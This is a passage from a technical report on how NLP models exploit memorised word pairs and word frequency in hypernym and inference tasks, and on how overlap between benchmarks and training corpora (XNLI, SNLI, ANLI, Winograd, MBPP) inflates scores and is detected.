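Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg repeated their experiments with a lexical split that discarded only about 30 percent of the pairs and divided the rest roughly 90 to 10 between training and test. The classifiers' performance "did not decrease dramatically". The researchers suggest that Levy and colleagues saw larger drops because their training sets were too small.

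The lexical splits left considerably less data for training than the random ones. Levy and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the pairs in the random split but only about 25 percent in the lexical split. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, the training share fell from 90 percent to about 63 percent. The number of category words may matter even more than the number of pairs. If BLESS has about 129 category words, dividing the vocabulary evenly leaves only about 65 from which to learn what category words have in common.

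Results on the Weeds dataset also support the dissent. Each word in it occurs only once in each position, so memorising which words came second helps a classifier little. Trained classifiers did worse there than on other datasets but still well above chance, so they must have learned something that carries over to new words.

The evidence for the dissent is incomplete, though. The paper gives no scores for its lexical splits. Its main measure also covers only the 100 pairs that a classifier ranks highest, and most classifiers were already close to perfect on it. A classifier could get much worse at judging less obvious pairs without its score dropping much.

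Training size cannot explain everything Levy and colleagues found. Their classifier that used only the second word's identity scored 0.960 on BLESS with a full-sized training set. The mismatched-pair test compares two rates for the same trained classifier, so a smaller training set would not obviously make them almost equal. Training on a random split cut down to the size of the lexical split would separate the effect of training size from that of memorisation. None of these papers reports that experiment, so the share of the drop due to memorisation remains unknown.

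The two sides agree that the classifiers do not capture the relation between the words. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg added 139 mismatched pairs, such as "rifle, animal" and "salmon, weapon", to a BLESS test set. Their best classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an unsupervised measure that compares the two words' contexts rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882.

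They attribute both results to classifiers learning which regions of the vector space contain category words. "Device" was in the BLESS training data and "appliance" in the test data, and the two have similar vectors. A classifier that has learned that "device" is a category word can therefore do well on "appliance" despite the lexical split, but it can also wrongly accept the pair "salmon, appliance".

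### Which split is closer to real use

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan defend the random split as more realistic. They argue that in most applications, at least one word of a new pair has already appeared in the training data, and that knowing how often that word is a hypernym is useful. They doubt that pairs of two unseen words are common enough to justify the restrictions of a lexical split.

This is a fair point about systems that will keep encountering the same category words, but the benefit depends on whether the false pairs they encounter in use resemble those in the dataset. If a system has to judge "salmon, weapon", a high prior for "weapon" will push it towards the wrong answer. A lexical split also discards pairs with one familiar and one new word, so it doesn't test how a system handles them.

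A lexical split guarantees less for language models than it did for these older classifiers. It keeps test words out of the fine-tuning pairs, but nearly all of them will have appeared in the model's pretraining data. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small model. Before any fine-tuning, it ranked a random true hypernym pair above a random false one 97 percent of the time.

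Reversing the words is another way to test whether a model has learned the relation. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compares sentences like "The word animal relates to dog" with their reversed forms, which have a different correct label. Reversal lowered accuracy on hypernym pairs by only 7 to 9 points. But a classifier with the form f(x) + g(y) + b can also pass this test, because it only needs to detect which position holds the category word, and it would still fail on an unrelated pair like "rifle, animal".

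## Familiar word pairs inside inference sentences

A pair of words can also predict a label when one is in the premise and the other is in the hypothesis. If "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis usually go with contradiction in training, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the two words appear in those positions. This cue depends on both words, unlike lexical memorisation, which needs only one familiar word.

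### Polarity and unseen pairs

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, call the label that most often accompanies a pair in the training data the pair's polarity. Here is an invented training set with four items:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves at sunset. | The ferry leaves at sunrise. | Contradiction |
| A man is fishing at sunset. | A man is fishing at sunrise. | Contradiction |
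| Two hikers photograph the sunset. | The hikers also photographed the sunrise. | Neutral |
| A boy is running over a footbridge. | A boy is on a bridge. | Entailment |

The pair (sunset, sunrise), with the premise word first, occurs in two contradictions and one neutral item, so its polarity is contradiction. The polarity of (footbridge, bridge) is entailment. Although both words in (sunrise, sunset) are familiar, no item has "sunrise" in the premise and "sunset" in the hypothesis, so the pair is unseen and has no polarity.

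Polarity often predicts the right answer, since an event that happens at sunset rarely also happens at sunrise. It predicts the wrong answer for items like the third one, and it provides no answer for unseen pairs. A person who knows that sunset and sunrise are opposites can recognize this whichever word comes first.

### Swapping antonyms

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used this last point to test three pre-BERT models trained on SNLI. The conditional encoder processes the premise and then the hypothesis, one word at a time. The decomposable attention model (DAM) matches each word with similar words in the other sentence. ESIM also matches words but takes their context into account.

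The researchers took contradictions from SNLI's training set that had one word of an antonym pair in each sentence, and swapped the two words. For example, "A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise" became "A soccer game occurring at sunrise" and "A basketball game is occurring at sunset". The label is still contradiction because antonymy is symmetric.

They also made a second version of each item by copying one of its sentences, so that premise and hypothesis differed only in the antonym. In this version, a soccer game at sunset contradicts a soccer game at sunrise, and nothing but the word pair can decide the label. These are the accuracies in percent:

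| Sentences | Test items | ESIM | DAM | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before the swap | 97.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Original | After the swap | 93.3 | 94.6 | 73.2 |
| Original | After the swap, unseen pairs only | 60.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Copied | Before the swap | 95.3 | 95.8 | 50.8 |
| Copied | After the swap | 93.3 | 92.9 | 48.0 |
| Copied | After the swap, unseen pairs only | 57.5 | 50.0 | 17.5 |

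DAM and ESIM score well overall after the swap. But most of the swapped pairs also occur in SNLI's training set in their new order, and 551 of the 620 have contradiction as their polarity. A program that answered with each pair's polarity would therefore score 89 percent without any information about which words are antonyms.

With the original sentences, DAM was right on 567 of 580 items with seen pairs and on 20 of 40 with unseen pairs. Its results can be broken down further by polarity. The last column follows from the published percentages:

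| Polarity of the swapped pair | Items | Correct, original sentences | Correct, copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 551 | 543 | 542 |
| Neutral or entailment | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| None (unseen pair) | 40 | 20 | 20 |

When DAM could use the original sentences, misleading polarity lowered its accuracy relatively little. It still got 24 of the 29 items right, so it was not simply following polarity. With copied sentences, it got fewer than half right, which is much stronger evidence that it had learned labels for particular word pairs.

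Forty items is a small sample, and some may repeat the same few pairs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 98 to 50 percent. Part of the fall could come from unfamiliar words rather than unfamiliar pairs, because a word that never appears in a premise with its antonym in the hypothesis may also be rare in premises generally.

Scores on seen pairs may also be high because a swapped item looks almost the same as a training item labelled contradiction, so a model insensitive to the swap would still label it correctly. To test this, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues replaced one antonym with a word related to the other. For example, "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but neither entails nor contradicts "An aged mother sits down". In one set of 294 such items whose label changed, ESIM made 131 errors. In 100 of these, it gave the altered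 item the same label as the original.

Failing to detect the swap cannot explain the errors on unseen pairs, though, because those items resemble training contradictions just as closely. A model that failed to detect the swap would have answered them correctly.

### Swapping hypernyms

Swapping a hypernym with its narrower word often changes the label. For example, "a girl is on a footbridge" entails "a girl is on a bridge", but not the other way round. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore labelled the swapped items by hand.

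| Sentences | Test items | ESIM | DAM | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before the swap | 89.8 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| Original | After the swap | 64.8 | 69.1 | 54.3 |
| Original | After the swap, unseen pairs only | 69.4 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Copied | Before the swap | 77.1 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| Copied | After the swap | 57.6 | 78.8 | 53.4 |
| Copied | After the swap, unseen pairs only | 52.7 | 66.6 | 47.2 |

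The swap reduced accuracy much more here than with antonyms, largely because the models kept giving the old label. With the original sentences, ESIM was right on only 31.5 percent of the items whose label had changed. Unseen pairs were no harder than the rest in the original sentences, and statistical tests showed no drop in accuracy for them in either context.

That evidence is weaker than it seems because the group of unseen pairs probably had only 36 items. All six percentages for the group correspond to whole numbers out of 36. With copied sentences, DAM scored 12 points lower on unseen pairs than on the whole set, and a test on so few items could easily miss a real difference of that size.

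Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that word vectors explain the contrast between hypernyms and antonyms. Pretrained vectors help a model recognise hypernyms, but opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors, which makes them hard to tell from synonyms.

The conditional encoder does not fit this explanation well. It learned its word vectors from SNLI alone, starting from random values, yet it did not do clearly worse on unseen hypernym pairs either. A simpler explanation is that a model can estimate how general each word is on its own, as the word-pair classifiers did. This would not work for antonyms, because a model cannot tell from "sunset" or "sunrise" alone that the other word is its opposite.

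### Accuracy and the number of training examples

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on how often a word pair appeared in its training data. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase, so "The man is holding a saxophone" might become "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set. Crowdworkers checked the items, and the researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1 percent, compared with 87.7 percent on SNLI's test set.

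Besides DAM and ESIM, they tested an encoder that represents each sentence separately, and KIM, a version of ESIM that has access to WordNet. They also wrote a program that looks up the relation between the two words in WordNet and picks the matching label. These are the accuracies in percent:

| System | SNLI test set | One-word test | One-word test, with MultiNLI added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
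| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Separate sentence encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |
| WordNet program | – | 85.8 | – |

ESIM and KIM score almost the same on SNLI's test set but 18 points apart on the new test. Total scores on the new test can be misleading, because 7,164 of its 8,193 items are contradictions. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent, more than any system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues recommend the test only as a supplement to SNLI.

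They then grouped the contradicting pairs by how many of SNLI's training contradictions had the same two words in the same positions. ESIM's accuracy rose steeply with that number:

| Training contradictions with the pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM needed only five to nine examples of a pair to get over 90 percent right, but it got most pairs wrong if it had never seen them in a contradiction. It scored 96.1 percent on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3.3 percent on planets. SNLI's test and training items come from the same kind of captions, so the SNLI score hides this weakness.

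Frequency may not be the only cause of the rise, because common pairs differ from rare ones in other ways. DAM, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, scored 46.2 percent on the contradicting pairs with the least similar vectors and 20.2 percent on those with the most similar. Both DAM and ESIM did poorly on countries and ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th", and Glockner and colleagues suspect that the words' similar vectors are the cause. Adding training examples of some pairs but not others would separate the effect of frequency from that of vector similarity.

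### When negation reverses the label

Another word in the sentence can also make a pair's usual label wrong. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. With "not", the inference runs in the other direction: if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a dataset called MoNLI around this reversal. Each of its 2,678 items was made by replacing a noun in an SNLI sentence with a broader or narrower one, and 1,202 of them contain "not".

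BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4 percent on the items without negation and 2.2 percent on those with it. Guessing would score 50 percent on both. BERT had evidently captured how the words were related but almost always failed to account for the "not". SNLI provides few examples to learn this from, because only 38 of its items have negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such items, to the training data hardly changed the results.

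Geiger and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on some of the negated items. They used a lexical split of the substituted words, with 1,002 items for training and 200 for testing. Unlike most such splits, it discarded nothing. Here are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Negated items, before | Negated items, after | SNLI, before | SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 22.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
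| BiLSTM | 37.9 | 93.5 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

All four models learned to handle new words under negation, but only BERT did so without getting much worse at SNLI. The knowledge of word relations came from pretraining. BERT reached 96.7 percent without SNLI training, but only 62.3 percent without either SNLI training or pretraining. ESIM scored 35.5 percent without pretrained vectors.

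These results are weaker evidence of reasoning than the scores imply. Every item in this fine-tuning set contains "not" and pairs a broader word with a narrower one. A model can therefore succeed by identifying which sentence has the broader word, as the linear classifiers for word pairs could, and always applying the reversed rule. The strong score for averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, fits this explanation. The test is also narrow, because 152 of its 200 items are built around "dog" or "building".

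Geiger and colleagues call their own behavioural evidence weak, so they also examined BERT's internal representations. They copied a representation from one item into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should if BERT stored the word relation there. The answer changed as expected consistently within several groups of items, the largest with 98. This suggests that BERT had learned the relation and its reversal for at least some kinds of words.

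### From BERT to the models of 2026

Pretrained language models soon did well on the one-word test. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports 92.2 percent for the smaller version of BERT and 94.2 percent for the larger, which matches the human estimate. Some of the remaining errors may not be real, since *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) found inconsistent labels in the test. The same paper also describes BERT getting the pair "sun-lit" and "moon-lit" right, which KIM missed because WordNet does not list it.

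BERT must have depended much less than ESIM on whether a word pair appeared in SNLI. ESIM's total implies that at least 30 percent of the items outside the synonym category had pairs that never occur in SNLI's contradictions. Even if the smaller BERT made all its errors on those items, it would have got about 70 percent of them right, compared with 40 percent for ESIM. The estimate is rough because the frequency count left out phrases such as "electric guitar".

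Pretraining makes it hard to say which word pairs are unseen for newer models, as Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. Antonym pairs are especially likely to be familiar. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (2025) reports that antonyms appear together in sentences unusually often, and warns that models might use this as a shortcut in sentence-completion tests.

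One recent test reversed the old contrast between antonyms and hypernyms. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026), language models were given the definitions of two words and asked for the relation in both directions. With five examples in the prompt, the models got both directions right for 73 percent of antonym pairs but only 18 percent of hypernym pairs. Familiarity with antonyms as pairs could have helped, though the models saw definitions and the task is quite different from NLI.

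MoNLI remains hard for small models that have not trained on it. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, and both scored 6.0 percent on the negated test items. Llama 3.2, prompted without examples, scored 43.5 percent with 1 billion parameters and 48.5 percent with 3 billion. The Llama scores are close to guessing, whereas BERT and RoBERTa consistently chose the wrong label. After fine-tuning on MoNLI's training set, BERT and RoBERTa were nearly perfect.

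Negation alone may not be the obstacle. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on claims such as "John visited PlaceA" after statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA". The model scored 98.9 percent with two irrelevant statements added. These items don't swap one word for another between statement and claim, so the model never has to combine negation with a relation between two words, as it must in MoNLI.

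All these models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading systems of 2026, which would probably do much better. None of these recent papers repeats Glockner and colleagues' count of how often a pair occurred in training, so whether accuracy still depends on pair frequency is an open question. There is good evidence, though, that language models use the frequency of single words.

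Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared how common the verbs in the premise and hypothesis are in ordinary text. In true inferences, the hypothesis usually has the more common verb, because general words like "talk" are more common than specific ones like "whisper". The researchers divided a test set into items that follow this pattern and items that reverse it, then fine-tuned four models on other inference data. The scores are areas under the curve, where higher is better:

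| Model | Follows pattern, before | Follows pattern, after | Reverses pattern, before | Reverses pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Almost all the improvement from fine-tuning was on items that follow the pattern. If a benchmark consists mostly of such items, its overall score will overstate how much the model has improved at inference. Removing familiar word pairs from the test set would not remove the cue, because the cue is not specific to any pair the model has seen.

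A successor to the one-word test takes a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis and replaces it in both, so the label should stay the same. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, generated many such variants of SNLI and MultiNLI items. Gemma-2-9b, Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned NLI models scored about as well on individual variants as on the originals. But when an item counted as correct only if a model labelled a given share of its variants correctly, most models fell below their original accuracy once that share passed about half.

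Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly, but this seems too strong for the fine-tuned ones. When those models got an original item right, they also got 97 percent of its variants right on average. The remaining errors show that changing a word can change a model's answer even when the reasoning is the same. The replacement words tend to be rarer in ordinary text than the originals, so word frequency might contribute, but the experiment did not test this.

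## Overlap inherited from source benchmarks and training corpora

A dataset's test items can overlap with a model's training data even when they are kept strictly apart from the dataset's own training items. Many benchmark makers take items from an older benchmark or from web text, and a model may have trained on that source. Splitting the new dataset differently cannot prevent this, because the overlap is with data outside it.

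### A benchmark made by translation

XNLI, the NLI benchmark in 15 languages, is itself a source for AfriXNLI. AfriXNLI consists of part of XNLI in English and French, and translations of that part into 16 African languages. Each language has 450 development items and 600 test items.

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, planned to compare three ready-made NLI models on AfriXNLI, but first checked in three steps whether they had already seen its items:

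1. Search XNLI's development and test sets for AfriXNLI's premise-hypothesis pairs. Of the 1,050 English pairs, 1,047 were there word for word.
2. Read the model cards, which are the descriptions that developers publish with their models. According to their cards, MiniLM and mDeBERTa had trained on XNLI's development set. The card for XLM-R-large mentions NLI data in 15 languages but not which parts of it.
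3. Compare each model's accuracy on the development and test sets. A model that has trained on only one of them should do better on that one.

None of these steps requires access to a model's training data. The third produced these accuracies, in percent, for the three languages that AfriXNLI and XNLI have in common:

| Model | English, development | English, test | French, development | French, test | Swahili, development | Swahili, test |
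|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 72.0 | 89.1 | 62.2 |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

The two smaller models score 11 to 27 points higher on the development sets than on the test sets. If the development and test items are equally hard, the whole gap is score inflation from memorization. The gap is widest in Swahili, probably because the models are weaker in Swahili and memorization corrects more answers that would otherwise be wrong.

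XLM-R-large has no such gap and answered every English test item correctly. Ogunade treats the claim that it trained on the test set as an inference, because only its scores suggest this. The model cards document that the two smaller models trained on the development set, and their scores confirm it. AfriXNLI's documentation and the text search both establish that the benchmark's items come from XNLI.

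That inference seems strong, because even a model with a true accuracy of 99 percent would get all 600 right only about once in 400 attempts, and NLI datasets usually contain some labels that careful readers dispute.

Ogunade dropped all three languages from the study. Keeping English for comparison would have been especially misleading. XLM-R-large averages 52.3 percent on the other 15 languages, so readers would have seen a 48-point gap between English and African languages without knowing how much of the English score came from memorization.

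The other 15 languages are not entirely free of overlap either, since a model might recognise an XNLI item in translation. The scores suggest that this helped little here. If XLM-R-large had trained on the test items and could recognise them in Yoruba or Zulu, it should have outscored mDeBERTa, whose model card lists only the development set. But it scored about two points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also differ in other ways, and both perform poorly in many of these languages. A model that performed well in them might recognise far more items.

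### The same questions in another format

A new benchmark can also reuse old items in a different format, as QNLI does with SQuAD's questions. If a model has memorised "gravity" as the answer to SQuAD's question about precipitation, it can label any QNLI item that uses this question by checking whether the sentence contains "gravity".

A model trained on SQuAD may have already seen QNLI's test questions, which are drawn from SQuAD. QNLI's own split prevents this only if the test questions come from SQuAD items the model has not seen. Fixing the separate ranking flaw in QNLI's first release did not remove this risk. A search for complete QNLI items could miss the overlap because SQuAD stores each question with a whole paragraph rather than a single sentence.

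Some dataset makers mark their files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the raw sources of a test set often lack its canary string. A filter that removed every marked copy of a derived benchmark could therefore leave its source in the training data.

### Searching a training corpus

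Zhang and colleagues describe three ways test items can get into a language model's training data. Developers may collect web pages where someone has posted the benchmark, or the public texts its passages came from. They may also store the test questions that researchers send to a model and use them to train the next one.

Developers who search for test items in their training text usually look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The developers of GLaM, a Google language model from 2021, searched more than 1.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). They called a test item clean only if none of its n-grams occurred there, with n varying between benchmarks. These are some of the results:

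| Benchmark | Main text in each item | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | Premise and hypothesis | 3.8% |
| ANLI, round 2 | Premise and hypothesis | 3.2% |
| ANLI, round 3 | Premise and hypothesis | 50.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Passage and question | 5.4% |
| DROP | Passage and question | 1.8% |
| TriviaQA | Question | 81.3% |
| Natural Questions | Question | 96.1% |

The benchmarks with long passages appear to have much more overlap than those with only questions, partly because the method gives longer texts more chances to match. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so with n = 8, a 60-word premise has 53 chances to match and a 10-word hypothesis has 3. A single match marks the whole item as overlapping.

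A premise copied from Wikipedia will match any training data that includes the same Wikipedia text, even if the hypothesis and label are absent. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, found signs of such false alarms. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets, then searched those examples for n-grams from up to 1,000 test items per benchmark. More than 99 percent of the ANLI items had a match. In the small selection they read, most of the matching text was in the premises, which also appeared in the DocNLI and HotpotQA datasets.

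This collection of text was different from GLaM's, so it does not prove that GLaM's matches were harmless, but it does show that a count like 3.8 percent clean does not imply that the other 96.2 percent was memorised. Premise matches are not always harmless, however. DocNLI is an inference dataset, and a premise that appears there with other labelled hypotheses could still reveal information about the correct label.

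Comparing scores on clean items with scores on all items is more informative than counting matches. Zha and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Items with a match | All items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.5% | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| MultiNLI, matched genres | 5.4% | 90.3 | 88.6 |
| NLI-FEVER | 68.9% | 77.8 | 73.6 |
| RACE, high-school questions | 28.8% | 81.6 | 78.7 |
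| ANLI, round 1 | 99.1% | 75.8 | – |

Scores fell by 0.1 points on average across all the benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that overlap had no significant effect on their results. Some of the larger changes are probably noise. Removing the 5.4 percent of MultiNLI items that matched could have lowered the model's score by only about half a point, even if it had answered all of them correctly. The reported drop is 1.8 points, so most of it must come from scoring the clean items on a small sample. The drops on NLI-FEVER and RACE are stronger evidence of an effect, but the difference between clean and matching items on each is slightly less than two standard errors. With some 40 benchmarks, chance could easily produce a few gaps of that size.

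ANLI has no clean score because almost no clean items were left. GLaM's search also left few clean items, with only 38 in ANLI's first round. At 50 percent accuracy, a score on 38 items has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. When a search marks nearly every item as overlapping, too few clean items remain to tell whether a score is inflated.

N-gram searches also miss overlap. Zha and colleagues' training data included most of SNLI's training set, yet an n-gram search found matches for only 0.5 percent of SNLI's test items. Every photograph used for the test set also has captions in SNLI's training set, but those captions use different words.

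### NLI items in more recent language models

A graded measure reduces the false alarms. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) scored each test item by the percentage of its tokens that fall within an 8-gram that also appears in the training text. In the duck pond item, the premise has 15 words and the hypothesis, "A child is near some water", has 6. If words count as tokens and only the premise is in the corpus, the score is 15/21, or 71 percent. If the whole item is in the corpus, the score is 100 percent. A threshold between these two scores would show whether the whole item was copied or only its premise.

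The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, using the design of Llama 3. At each threshold, they subtracted accuracy on the clean items from accuracy on all items.

Madaan and colleagues found almost no inflation on five NLI benchmarks. HANS, a set of sentences that defeat simple word-matching rules, had few or no matches in the training data. Large parts of SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI, a benchmark of everyday explanations, matched at low thresholds, but removing those items did not change accuracy. Nearly all of ANLI matched. Its estimated inflation jumped at the lowest threshold, where very few items counted as clean, and then moved erratically, so they dismiss the jump as an artefact.

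The 70-billion-parameter model provides most of the evidence here. The smaller model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS during this training, so overlap could have done little to inflate its accuracy. The comparison also depends on an 8-gram search, which would miss reworded items.

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items on which Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, disagreed with the official label, and found that all were open to interpretation to some degree. For one item, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the model's answer. A model that had memorised MultiNLI's labels would have reproduced them even where readers disagree, as XLM-R-large appears to have done with XNLI's. The disagreements therefore suggest that Llama 3.1 was not simply reproducing memorised labels, though it could still have memorised other items.

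These models are now two years old. The results are reassuring about NLI scores from that time, but they may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which were trained on different data.

### Test items planted in pretraining

A model might not use the labels even if its training corpus contains them. Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested this in *Data Contamination* by pretraining BERT on Wikipedia text to which they had added labelled items from SNLI and two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and SST-5. For each dataset, they added the training items and a random half of the test items. They then fine-tuned the model on the training items.

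Before fine-tuning, they hid the labels and measured how much more often the model could fill them in for planted test items than for the others, a difference they call memorisation. After fine-tuning, they measured the difference in accuracy between the two halves, which they call exploitation. They chose the planted items at random, so neither half should be harder than the other. This avoids unequal difficulty, the main weakness of comparing clean and matching items in an existing corpus.

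The effects were largest on SST-5, in which a model rates sentences on a five-level scale. With 200 copies of each item in a corpus of 60 million tokens, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But memorisation did not always lead to exploitation. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, the smaller version of BERT showed 15 points of memorisation and less than 1 point of exploitation.

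The effects at 100 copies were modest for both SNLI and the sentiment datasets. Exploitation in the smaller BERT was between 2 and 6 points when there was little other text and shrank as the researchers added more. In the larger BERT, it appeared only with at least 300 million tokens and grew to between 2 and 4 points. SST-5 items planted in the first third of pretraining produced up to 17 points of exploitation, while those planted in the last third produced none under BERT's usual schedule, in which each successive example changes the model less.

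The implications for modern models are unclear. A hundred labelled copies of every item is a lot, which suggests that a few stray copies would have little effect. But BERT is trained to predict a random 15 percent of the tokens, which often leaves out the label, whereas most current models are trained to predict every token in turn. When Magar and Schwartz trained BERT to predict the labels more often, both memorisation and exploitation rose. Larger models also memorise more.

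In this report, "contamination" means that benchmark material is present in the training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a narrower usage, in which overlap that does not improve performance counts as "non-contamination". A benchmark that is 96 percent contaminated by an n-gram count could therefore be uncontaminated under the narrower definition.

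### Similar sentences in pretraining text

A corpus may also contain sentences that resemble a test item without copying it. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* examines this for questions about what a pronoun refers to, such as who "he" is in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy". The researchers searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences containing the test item's two key phrases, here "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", in the same order and within ten words of each other. They then scored each sentence by how many words it shared with the test item, giving rare words more weight.

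An exact copy of the example scored 43.0. A sentence about a man who couldn't lift something "because it was so heavy" scored 36.1, and one about a truck driver with a bad back scored 18.9. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on items with and without any such sentence in the training text, with the number of items in brackets:

| Test set | BERT, match | BERT, no match | RoBERTa, match | RoBERTa, no match |
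|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 79.2 (53) | 69.5 (220) | 91.7 (252) | 85.7 (21) |
| DPR | 86.9 (246) | 83.9 (318) | 94.1 (306) | 91.8 (258) |
| Winogrande | 59.1 (220) | 53.7 (1,047) | 55.8 (317) | 50.6 (950) |

The paper marks all six differences as statistically significant, but the published counts do not support this. None is larger than 1.6 standard errors, and the usual minimum is about 2. But all six point the same way, and combining the three test sets gives a difference of slightly more than two standard errors for each model, so some real difference is likely. Its cause is less clear, and the researchers warn that the matching items may simply be easier.

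RoBERTa's 252 matches on the Winograd Schema Challenge may be another case of inherited overlap. RoBERTa had more pretraining text than BERT, but its match count was less than 50% higher on the other two test sets and almost five times as high on this one. The researchers had also fine-tuned RoBERTa on WNLI and included WNLI's training set in the search. WNLI contains the same kind of sentences as the Winograd Schema Challenge, so many of the extra matches probably come from its training set.

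To reduce overlap, the researchers then collected 64,301 new pronoun questions from Reddit comments, which were not in the pretraining text of BERT or RoBERTa. About a quarter of the new test items still had a similar sentence in the training text, but this made little difference to the scores. BERT scored 69.6 percent on items with a match and 67.4 percent on the rest, while RoBERTa scored 76.1 and 76.8 percent.

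### Semantic duplicates

The search for pronoun sentences still depended on shared words, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which can have almost no words in common with a test item. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, including all of the post-training data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the closest training texts and then had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

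Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each part of the training data. For example, one task is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same. When the researchers pooled the parts, 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, also had at least one duplicate among their 100 closest matches.

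Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But false positives inflate the figures. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicates would have a 99.6 percent chance of at least one false match. A second, stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs and must have removed many of these errors, but the figures are lower bounds only if it removed nearly all of them. The result for MBPP is still plausible because its tasks are common exercises.

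Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates that the researchers had confirmed. These are the shares removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Any shared run of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Filtering can also miss exact copies. One of Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

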